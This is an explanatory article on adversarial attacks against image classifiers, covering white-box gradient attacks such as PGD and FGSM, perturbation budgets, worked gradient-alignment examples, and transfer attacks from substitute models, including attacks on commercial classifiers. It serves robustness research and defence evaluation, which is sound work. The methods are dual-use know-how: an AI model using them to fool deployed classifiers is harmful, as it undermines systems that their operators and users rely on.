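# White-box gradient attacks and black-box attacks on image classifiers

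## Adversarial images and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that an image classifier gets it wrong. Methods for making these images are called attacks. A white-box attack uses the target model's weights and code, typically to calculate which way to change each pixel. A black-box attack uses only the target's outputs or a different model that the attacker controls. White-box attacks usually find more errors because the attacker knows more. When a black-box attack finds more, researchers tend to suspect that a defence has disrupted the white-box calculation without removing the errors.

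Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network, had labelled correctly. The changes were hard to see, but AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in the paper's printed sample an ostrich. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method the same year.

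### The classifier and its two gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 unless stated otherwise. The classifier is a function that turns this list into a score for each possible class, and its label is the class with the highest score. The scores are normally probabilities that add up to 1. The function depends on the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there are often many millions of them.

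Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong a model with weights θ is about an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each adjustable number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights (∇θL) to change the weights slightly so that the loss falls, while the images stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels (∇xL) to change the image so that the loss rises. Both gradients are computed by backpropagation, an algorithm that carries derivatives backwards through a network layer by layer. The pixel gradient is exact when backpropagation runs through the whole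 target model. The standard attack that uses this gradient is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps to increase the loss and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted limit if needed.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a model simple enough to work out by hand to explain why changes too small to notice can flip a label. In this model, a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n. Each value changes by only ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with ε = 0.0314 the score rises by about 96m. If the signs of the changes were random and the weights were all the same size, most of the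 contributions would cancel and the score would typically shift by less than 2m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same arithmetic to apply.

Szegedy and colleagues had already compared adversarial and random changes on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, reduced it only to 51%.

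### Datasets and networks

Most of the experiments use MNIST or one of two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 10,000 images for testing. The usual version of ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation.

Many of the target models are ResNets. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced these networks in versions from 18 to 152 layers. A ResNet consists of small blocks of layers, and a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the block has to learn only how the output should differ from the input. This made very deep networks much easier to train. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

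### The perturbation budget

The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, δ. Most papers measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²). The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example as an altered image that lies within ε of the original and that the model misclassifies. Some papers also require the model to have classified the original correctly.

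The most common ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change every value in the image by up to eight levels, raising some and lowering others. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers that keep the 0-to-255 scale write the same budget as ε = 8.

An ℓ2 limit applies to the perturbation as a whole, so a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a shift of only about 2.3 intensity levels per value if spread evenly over all 3,072 values, or half the full range if confined to a single value. A perturbation that shifts every value by the full 8/255 allowed under the ℓ∞ limit has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so robustness figures under the two norms are not comparable.

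Budgets also differ by dataset. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 is normal because each pixel represents either ink or no ink, and a reader can still tell which after a large change. But Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust to such an attack.

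Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect these limits. They argue that norms are still useful because the limits are exact enough to test against, and because a model that fails under such tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

### Goals and scores

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "ostrich". Targeted attacks take more work. The benchmark of transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

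Attacks also differ in what they optimise. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the two problems side by side:

- find the x′ that maximises the loss, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε;
- find the x′ that minimises ‖x′ − x‖, subject to the model getting x′ wrong.

PGD tries to increase the model's loss while keeping the perturbation within a fixed budget, ε. The boundary attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and reduces its distance to the original. The two kinds of attack can be compared by counting the images for which a distance-minimising attack finds an error within ε, or by searching for the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds. Finding the exact maximum loss or minimum distance is impractical for a large network, so every attack gives an approximation.

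Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, so a stronger attack lowers it. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, but they use different denominators. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count successes only among images that the model classified correctly before the attack, while Wang and colleagues divide by all adversarial examples.

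A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, to 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and to 45.8% under twenty steps. The weights and the perturbation budget were the same throughout. Each of these figures is only an upper bound on the quantity of interest, the model's accuracy under the best possible attack.

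That model was a product of adversarial training, the defence that comes up most often in comparisons of attacks. The idea is to make adversarial examples during training and teach the model their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues made this cheap enough to be practical by using FGSM, and on MNIST the error rate of one type of network on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, and wrote the aim as

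min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which calls for pixel gradients. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which calls for weight gradients.

Defences have improved since then but remain incomplete. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the ranking's best robust accuracies as 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at the smaller budget of 4/255, with no listed model newer than 2024. Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 ranking score an average of 7.59 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design.

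### Levels of access

An attacker with the weights and the code can compute the exact gradient and run PGD. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of the training data and any defence in place. Carlini and colleagues justify assuming the attacker knows this much by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. BPDA, a method that replaces a hard-to-differentiate part of the model with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, also needs white-box access.

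An attacker who can see a model's class scores but not its weights can still tell whether a small change to an image lowered the model's probability for the true class. Score-based attacks test changes this way, and many use the results to estimate the gradient and then take the same kind of steps as PGD.

Decision-based attacks use only the final label. In each query, the attacker submits one image and learns only which side of a decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) it lies on. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which is about a defense against score-based attacks, describes those attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones. Working from labels alone takes many queries, often up to tens of thousands according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*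 (2026). NIST gives a lower figure for recent black-box techniques, typically under 1,000.

Some attackers cannot query the target while they prepare the image. If they have training data similar to the target's, they can train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the resulting images to the target. This is a transfer attack, and it works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. Many papers call the substitute a "surrogate" and the target a "victim". The benchmark from Wang and colleagues uses a ResNet-50 as the default substitute and a budget of 16/255, four times what RobustBench allows on ImageNet, so a high success rate there is little evidence that an attack would succeed at 4/255.

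These levels cannot be strictly ranked. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) regard their label-only boundary attack as needing less knowledge than a transfer attack because it requires no training data. But a transfer attack may need no queries. Some attackers combine the two approaches by training the substitute model on the target's outputs. NIST uses "grey-box" for intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

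### Reasons for comparing attacks

One reason to test black-box attacks is to judge the risk to a deployed model. Brendel and colleagues observe that deployed systems seldom reveal their gradients, or even their class scores, so a white-box result may overstate what an outsider can do. If label-only and transfer attacks perform nearly as well as PGD, a white-box attack, keeping the weights secret gives little protection. Real attackers can also be less sophisticated than black-box experiments assume. NIST describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

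Black-box attacks also help check whether a defence was tested hard enough. Random testing is a poor guide to the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. An attack searches for the failure directly, but when it finds none, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak. Many defences have looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise running black-box attacks alongside white-box ones and comparing the results image by image. The black-box attacks should almost always do worse. If they do better, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

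## Why the exact gradient should give the strongest attack

PGD raises the loss in small steps and keeps the image within the budget. If x is the original image, xᵗ the image after t steps and g the gradient ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y), the next image is

- for an ℓ∞ budget, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(g));
- for an ℓ2 budget, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · g/‖g‖₂).

Here α is the step size, and sign(g) replaces each positive entry of g with +1 and each negative entry with −1. The projection Π replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest image inside it. Attack code usually also clips every pixel value to the range 0 to 1.

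The ℓ2 step uses only the gradient's direction, and the ℓ∞ step uses only the signs of its entries. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, explain why in terms of the inner product a·b, the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries. Among all moves of size 1, the one with the largest inner product with the gradient g is sign(g) in the ℓ∞ norm and g/‖g‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm.

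### One iteration by hand

Suppose an image has three pixels, (0.50, 0.20, 0.70), and the attack has a budget of ε = 0.01 and a step size of α = 0.004. Earlier steps have produced the perturbation (0.008, −0.002, 0.004), and backpropagation at the current image gives the gradient g = (3, −1, 2).

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the step uses the gradient's signs, (+1, −1, +1), so it adds (0.004, −0.004, 0.004) and the perturbation becomes (0.012, −0.006, 0.008). The first entry is over the limit, so the projection cuts it to 0.010 and leaves the other two unchanged. The new image is (0.510, 0.194, 0.708), and the attacker computes the next gradient at that image.

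Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides g by its length, √14 ≈ 3.74, and multiplies by 0.004. The step is about (0.0032, −0.0011, 0.0021), and most of it goes to the pixel with the steepest slope. The new perturbation is about 0.0131 long, which is over the limit, so the projection multiplies all three entries by 0.76.

FGSM is the one-step case for an ℓ∞ budget, x + ε · sign(g), which uses the whole budget at once. On a linear model, no other perturbation within that budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a single step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A single step is not generally optimal against deep networks, and Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was introduced to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a serious test of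 robustness.

### Step size, number of steps and starting point

In T steps of size α, no pixel can move further than T·α, so T·α should be well above ε. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4, enough to cross from one side of the budget to the other and back. When T·α is too small, PGD can be weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this on tabular cybersecurity data, where PGD was weaker with steps of 0.01 and became stronger only when the steps reached about 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, while FGSM uses a full budget of 0.3 in one step.

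Steps that are too large overshoot the peaks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest robust accuracy. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image so far. When all the attacks maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 models. The average difference was small, with robust accuracy at 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the ε/4 version.

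The number of steps can matter far more. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks, each with a simple classifier on top. They measured the share of correctly classified images for which the true class stayed ahead of its original runner-up. For ViT-B/16, that share was 60.1% after 10 steps of PGD and 8.4% after 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, it fell by only 2.0 percentage points over the same range. Across the 42 networks, the ten-step result did not predict how much further the share would fall in a longer attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate still rises. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect white-box attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that took a million.

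Attackers also usually start from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and repeat the attack from several such points. An image counts as robust only if every run fails. The accuracy of the MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps. Random starts also help on newer architectures. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three starts per image raised PGD's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions together.

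### What a borrowed gradient loses

An attacker may instead step along another vector ĝ, such as the gradient of a substitute model. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) calculated how much this weakens the attack. Their argument compares two steps, not two attackers, because an attacker who has the weights can also run black-box attacks.

For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is approximately linear:

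L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·g.

The gain is therefore the inner product δ·g. With an ℓ2 budget, the white-box attacker chooses δ = εg/‖g‖ and gains ε‖g‖, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The other attacker chooses δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖ and gains ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖. Because ĝ·g equals ‖ĝ‖‖g‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors,

ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos φ ≤ ε‖g‖.

The two sides are equal only when ĝ points in exactly the same direction as g. Dividing the gain from ĝ by the gain from g leaves

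cos φ = (ĝ·g) / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖),

which is the gradient alignment. An alignment of 1 keeps the whole gain, an alignment of 0 keeps none of it, and a negative alignment lowers the target's loss. The length of ĝ makes no difference. Random noise has an alignment of zero on average, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, and in high dimensions it rarely strays far from that. For a network with 268,203 inputs, the size of the ImageNet model that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, a random direction typically has an alignment of about 0.002 in one direction or the other.

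The remaining factor, ‖g‖, is a property of the target, so it is the same for every attacker. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, tends to shrink ‖g‖ and makes a classifier of a given type harder to attack. The section on transfer attacks covers how well the gradients of separately trained models align in practice.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the best step is ε·sign(g), and its gain is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries:

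ε · Σ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

To first order, a step of size ε along sign(g), where g is the exact gradient, raises the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. A step along sign(ĝ), where ĝ is an estimate of g, raises it by ε · Σ sign(ĝᵢ)gᵢ. Each entry with the wrong sign subtracts |gᵢ| instead of adding it, so if the wrong entries hold a share w of the ℓ1 norm, the attacker keeps a fraction 1 − 2w of the exact gradient's gain.

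Suppose the exact gradient for a three-pixel image is g = (3, −1, 2), the borrowed gradient is ĝ = (2, 1, 1), ε = 0.01, and both attackers start from the original image. The borrowed gradient has the wrong sign only for the second pixel, so the exact sign step gains 0.01 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.06 and the borrowed one gains 0.01 × (3 − 1 + 2) = 0.04. Under the ℓ2 budget, ĝ·g = 6 − 1 + 2 = 7, and the cosine between the gradients is 7/(√6 × √14) ≈ 0.76, so the borrowed step gains about 76% as much as the exact one.

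| Budget of 0.01 | Gain with g | Gain with ĝ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.67 |
| ℓ2 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.76 |

For the ℓ2 step, the cosine between a borrowed gradient and g equals the share of the first-order loss increase that the attack keeps. This rule doesn't generally hold for the ℓ∞ step, which uses only the gradient's signs. A borrowed gradient of (1, −5, 1) has a cosine of 0.51 with g, but its signs all match those of g, so it gives the same increase as g under the ℓ∞ budget.

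Demontis and colleagues leave the limits of the pixel range out of this derivation. The omission is harmless for ℓ∞, because each pixel should still move as far as possible in the direction of the gradient's sign. It matters slightly for ℓ2. If a pixel is already fully white, clipping wastes the part of the step that would have brightened it, which the attacker could have used on other pixels.

### What the argument assumes

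The inequality is a fair comparison of the two attacks only under four conditions, any of which can fail: the computed gradient is the real model's gradient, the loss is nearly linear over a step, a higher loss leads to errors, and both attackers have the same budget.

Rounding alone can make the computed gradient differ from the true one. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, every term in the cross-entropy gradient becomes tiny, and the computer may store it as exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if an adversarial example is close by. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. They divided the model's raw class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This kept the scores in the same order, so the predicted labels didn't change, but it restored the gradient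 and made the model's robust accuracy under PGD much lower.

The linear approximation can fail within a single step. Suppose that raising one pixel by δ changes the loss by 3δ − 400δ². The slope at the start is 3, so the linear formula gives a gain of 0.03 for a step of 0.01, but the loss falls by 0.01. The loss peaks at δ = 0.00375, and an attacker taking smaller steps would come close to that peak.

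Huang and colleagues measured the error of the linear prediction on 39,172 network-image pairs. They took one full-budget ℓ2 step and recorded how much it cut the true class's lead over the runner-up. The prediction, ε‖g‖, usually overestimated the cut, which exceeded it in only 2,741 pairs (about 7%). The step never widened the lead, so the exact gradient pointed in the right direction. In a sample of 600 perturbations, most of the further gain from ten-step PGD came from movement at right angles to the first gradient, which a single gradient step cannot make.

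Other measurements indicate how quickly the gradient changes as an attack moves away from the original image. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means the input space is divided into a huge number of regions and the output is a linear function of the pixels within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counts these regions along the line from an image to its FGSM version and finds many of them, packed more densely than along random lines. The network is therefore not strictly linear along that line, but neighbouring regions can have similar slopes. Ilyas and colleagues found that successive gradients along an attack on ImageNet images typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Mądry and colleagues found that the correlation between successful perturbations and the original image's gradient weakened as the budget grew, and some perturbations even had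 a negative inner product with that gradient. PGD accounts for these changes by computing a new gradient at every step.

However, a slowly turning gradient does not show whether a model is easy to fool. Durgule recorded PGD's path on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The similarity between successive gradients looked much the same across adversarially trained networks, even when their robust accuracies differed substantially.

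A higher loss also doesn't always make the predicted label wrong. For example, a model might give three classes the probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, where the first class is correct. One perturbation changes them to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, which raises the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 1.02, but the predicted label stays correct. Another changes them to 0.39, 0.41 and 0.20, which raises the loss only to 0.94 but makes the predicted label wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation.

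A margin loss avoids this problem. It subtracts the true class's raw score from the highest wrong-class score, so it is positive exactly when the model makes a mistake. Across the 43 models that Croce and Hein tested, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 49.46%. The average fell to 48.53% with a version that also divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The choice of loss made a much bigger difference than the choice between Auto-PGD and a well-tuned fixed step, although vanishing gradients may account for part of the loss's effect.

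A borrowed gradient with a larger budget can give a stronger attack than the exact gradient, even when nothing is wrong with the exact gradient. In the three-pixel example, the borrowed sign step gained 0.04 at ε = 0.01, and the exact one gained 0.06. At ε = 0.016, the borrowed step would gain 0.064, more than the exact step gained at ε = 0.01.

### How little accuracy an undefended model demands

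Part of the gain may be enough to change the label. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.05, about 13 intensity levels, on 1,000 random ImageNet images. They set a randomly chosen 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random. The step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

The ℓ∞ formula gives the expected gain of such a step. Each correct entry contributes ε|gᵢ|. Each random entry contributes either ε|gᵢ| or −ε|gᵢ| with equal probability, so its average contribution is zero. A random fifth of the entries holds, on average, a fifth of the ℓ1 norm, so the expected gain is

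0.2 · ε‖g‖₁,

a fifth of what the exact gradient would give. Counting the lucky guesses, about 60% of the signs are right, only ten percentage points better than chance. With hundreds of thousands of inputs, the random contributions nearly cancel, and the actual first-order gain on any one image should be close to the average unless a few pixels dominate the gradient.

An attacker who knows which gradient entries are largest can gain more from the same number of correct signs. If the gradient is (3, −1, 2), knowing only the first sign and guessing the others keeps, on average, half the gain from knowing all three. Knowing one randomly chosen sign instead keeps a third. Ilyas and colleagues tried both ways of choosing the signs, and the random choice is the harder test.

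To first order, a fifth of the gain at ε = 0.05 equals the full gain at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5 intensity levels), and exact FGSM is already effective at that size. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports FGSM error rates of around 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets between 2 and 32 levels. The match with the 60% from Ilyas and colleagues is rough, since the networks and the ways of counting errors may differ, but it suggests that the partial step succeeded because the budget was generous. A single step also soon gains little from a larger budget, since the sixteenfold increase in the survey changes the error rate by only a few points.

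On an undefended model, attacks using a poor gradient and an exact one can have similar success rates even when their first-order gains differ by a factor of five. Attackers who only estimate the gradient from queries can therefore still be effective. The success rates should differ more when the perturbation budget is small or the model is robust. At ε = 0.01, a step with a fifth of the exact gradient's gain achieves no more than an exact-gradient step of half an intensity level.

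### The best step and the best final image

All of this supports the exact gradient as the best guide to the next small step, but it does not guarantee the best final image, because a series of locally best steps can end at a peak in the loss that is lower than others within the budget. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.01 in either direction. Brightening it raises the loss by 0.2 at a change of 0.003, after which the loss falls. Darkening it first lowers the loss slightly and then raises it by 1.0 at the edge of the budget. The exact gradient at the original image points towards brightening, so PGD with small steps stops at the lower peak. A substitute model whose gradient points towards darkening throughout would lead its attacker to the higher one.

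Random starts are the usual remedy, since a run that begins on the far side of the dip climbs to the higher peak. Demontis and colleagues add a second run that starts from an image of the opposite class, projected into the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different peaks, far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions, but the losses at those peaks were very similar, with no outliers. On those networks, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training, the attack was about equally strong whichever peak it reached. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that much higher, isolated peaks could still exist where gradient methods seldom find them.

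## Transfer attacks from a substitute model

A transfer attack uses the same PGD steps as a white-box attack, but the attacker computes every gradient on a substitute model and sends only the finished image to the target. The attacker therefore cannot tell, while making the image, whether a step that raises the substitute's loss lowers the target's loss.

An attacker with enough labelled images can train the substitute on them, or download a public network trained on similar data. An attacker without labelled data can send images to the target and train the substitute on the labels that come back. That takes hundreds or thousands of queries, but the substitute then imitates the target, including some of its mistakes.

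### A substitute trained on the target's labels

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, carried out the first attack of this kind on commercially hosted classifiers. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service, which trained a network on them with 94.97% accuracy and revealed only the labels it predicted. They started the attack from other images, either 150 from the MNIST test set or 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad.

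They then repeated three steps. They asked MetaMind to label the images, trained a substitute on the labels, and made one new image from each old one by adding

λ · sign(J(x)),

where J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's output for the class that MetaMind had assigned, and λ = 0.1. The new image lies in a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so its label helps to locate the decision boundary. Random noise images did not work as training data. Each round doubled the collection, and after six rounds the 100 hand-drawn digits had become 6,400 images.

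The substitutes were poor digit classifiers, with accuracies of 81.20% (from the MNIST images) and 67.00% (from the hand-drawn ones). MetaMind's network still misclassified 84.24% and 78.72%, respectively, of the FGSM images made on them at ε = 0.3. About five percentage points of each rate may be digits that the network would have misclassified without the attack, because the rates cover all 10,000 test images. In a similar test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as or better than those from substitutes with 71.42%.

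Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers trained by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries to each, Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with a logistic regression substitute, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. These were undefended models from 2016, attacked with a generous perturbation budget, so the results are little evidence of how well present-day defences work.

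### Why the examples transfer

The last section showed that, to first order and under an ℓ2 budget, the gain from a substitute model's gradient equals the exact gradient's gain multiplied by the cosine between the two gradients. Transfer therefore requires separately trained models to have gradients that point in broadly similar directions. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists several explanations for this similarity. One is that images contain patterns that correlate with the labels but are too faint for people to notice. Different models trained for the same task can learn the same patterns, and a perturbation that alters those patterns misleads all of them.

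Papernot and colleagues tested whether the signs of their substitutes' gradients were related to those of a target's. For each pixel, they counted how often both gradients were positive and compared this with the count expected if the signs were independent. The total discrepancy was at least 61,403 for every substitute, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most in the middle of the image, where the digits are. However, a larger discrepancy did not necessarily mean more transfer. The substitute with the smallest discrepancy had the highest transfer rate in the comparison, 75.74% at ε = 0.4, compared with 61.17% for the substitute with the largest.

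Demontis and colleagues measured the cosine directly. They trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the targets and a different 5,900 for the substitutes, with no queries. The classifiers included linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. For each pair, they compared the gradient alignment on unaltered test images with two results of actual attacks:

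- the correlation between the perturbation made on the substitute and the one made on the target;
- the target's error rate under the transfer attack divided by its error rate under the white-box attack.

Both rose with alignment, and both relationships were statistically significant. Alignment can therefore be used to predict how a transfer attack will compare with a white-box one, using only one gradient from each model and without running an attack. It predicts only relative damage, because the absolute damage also depends on the size of the target's gradient. Gradient size indicates vulnerability only among classifiers of the same type. A weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the models but was not the easiest to fool.

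The complexity of the substitute matters for a different reason, which is that it affects how much the loss depends on the particular training data. Demontis and colleagues retrained each substitute on ten training sets drawn from the same source and measured how much its loss at a given image varied. The loss of weakly regularised models varied more, so a peak that PGD finds on one such model may be missing from another trained on slightly different digits, let alone from the target. The loss of strongly regularised substitutes varied less, and attacks made on them transferred better on average. These attacks transferred about as well when the substitutes were trained on a fifth of the data.

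A transfer attack can also fool models that have no usable gradient by design. Random forests classify an image by comparing pixel values with fixed thresholds, so the attacker cannot backpropagate through them. Adversarial examples made on most of the other models still fooled random forests. One tree classified the digit as an 8 if a particular pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

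### Making transfer stronger

An attacker who knows something about the target can choose a similar substitute. Among nine substitutes that Papernot and colleagues tested against one convolutional network, the six with convolutional layers had transfer rates of 61% to 76%, and the three without had rates of 43% to 54%. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression. This may be why, after 800 queries, a logistic regression substitute had a transfer rate of 96.19% against it, compared with 87.44% for a neural network. After 6,400 queries, the two rates were about the same.

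Using the whole budget also helps an attack transfer. Suppose that moving an image in some direction crosses the substitute's decision boundary at a distance of 0.010 and the target's at 0.013. An attack that makes the smallest successful change to the image stops just past 0.010 and fails on the target. One that continues to a budget of 0.03 succeeds on both, and the substitute gives the wrong label with more confidence. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues used attacks that maximise the substitute's confidence in the wrong class.

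But taking more steps on the substitute can make an attack transfer worse. Wang and colleagues made examples on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and tested them on other ImageNet networks. The plain iterative attack, which is PGD without a random start, fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, while FGSM fooled it on only 49.2%. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, FGSM did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for the iterative attack. This is probably because small steps follow details of the loss surface that are specific to the ResNet-50.

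Momentum reduces this problem by adding up the gradients from successive steps:

vᵗ⁺¹ = μvᵗ + gᵗ/‖gᵗ‖₁,

where gᵗ is the substitute's gradient at step t, and the attack moves along sign(vᵗ⁺¹). With the usual setting of μ = 1, all past gradients count equally, so one unusual gradient seldom changes a pixel's direction. Variance tuning goes further and adjusts each gradient using the average gradient at random points near the current image. Both methods keep the directions that persist across a neighbourhood. GRA, a later gradient-based method, did better still in the same benchmark.

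| Attack made on ResNet-50, 16/255 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Plain iterative attack | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| With momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

The four iterative attacks have nearly equal success rates on the substitute, so the attacker can learn almost nothing from those rates about how well each attack will work on other models. The last column is for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All the attacks transferred less well to it than to VGG-16, which is closer in design to the ResNet-50.

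Varying the input can also keep an attack from relying on details peculiar to one model. Djilani and colleagues tested a version of the momentum attack that randomly resizes the image before about half of its gradient calculations. On an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255, the resizing raised the success rate from 57.77% to 71.31%.

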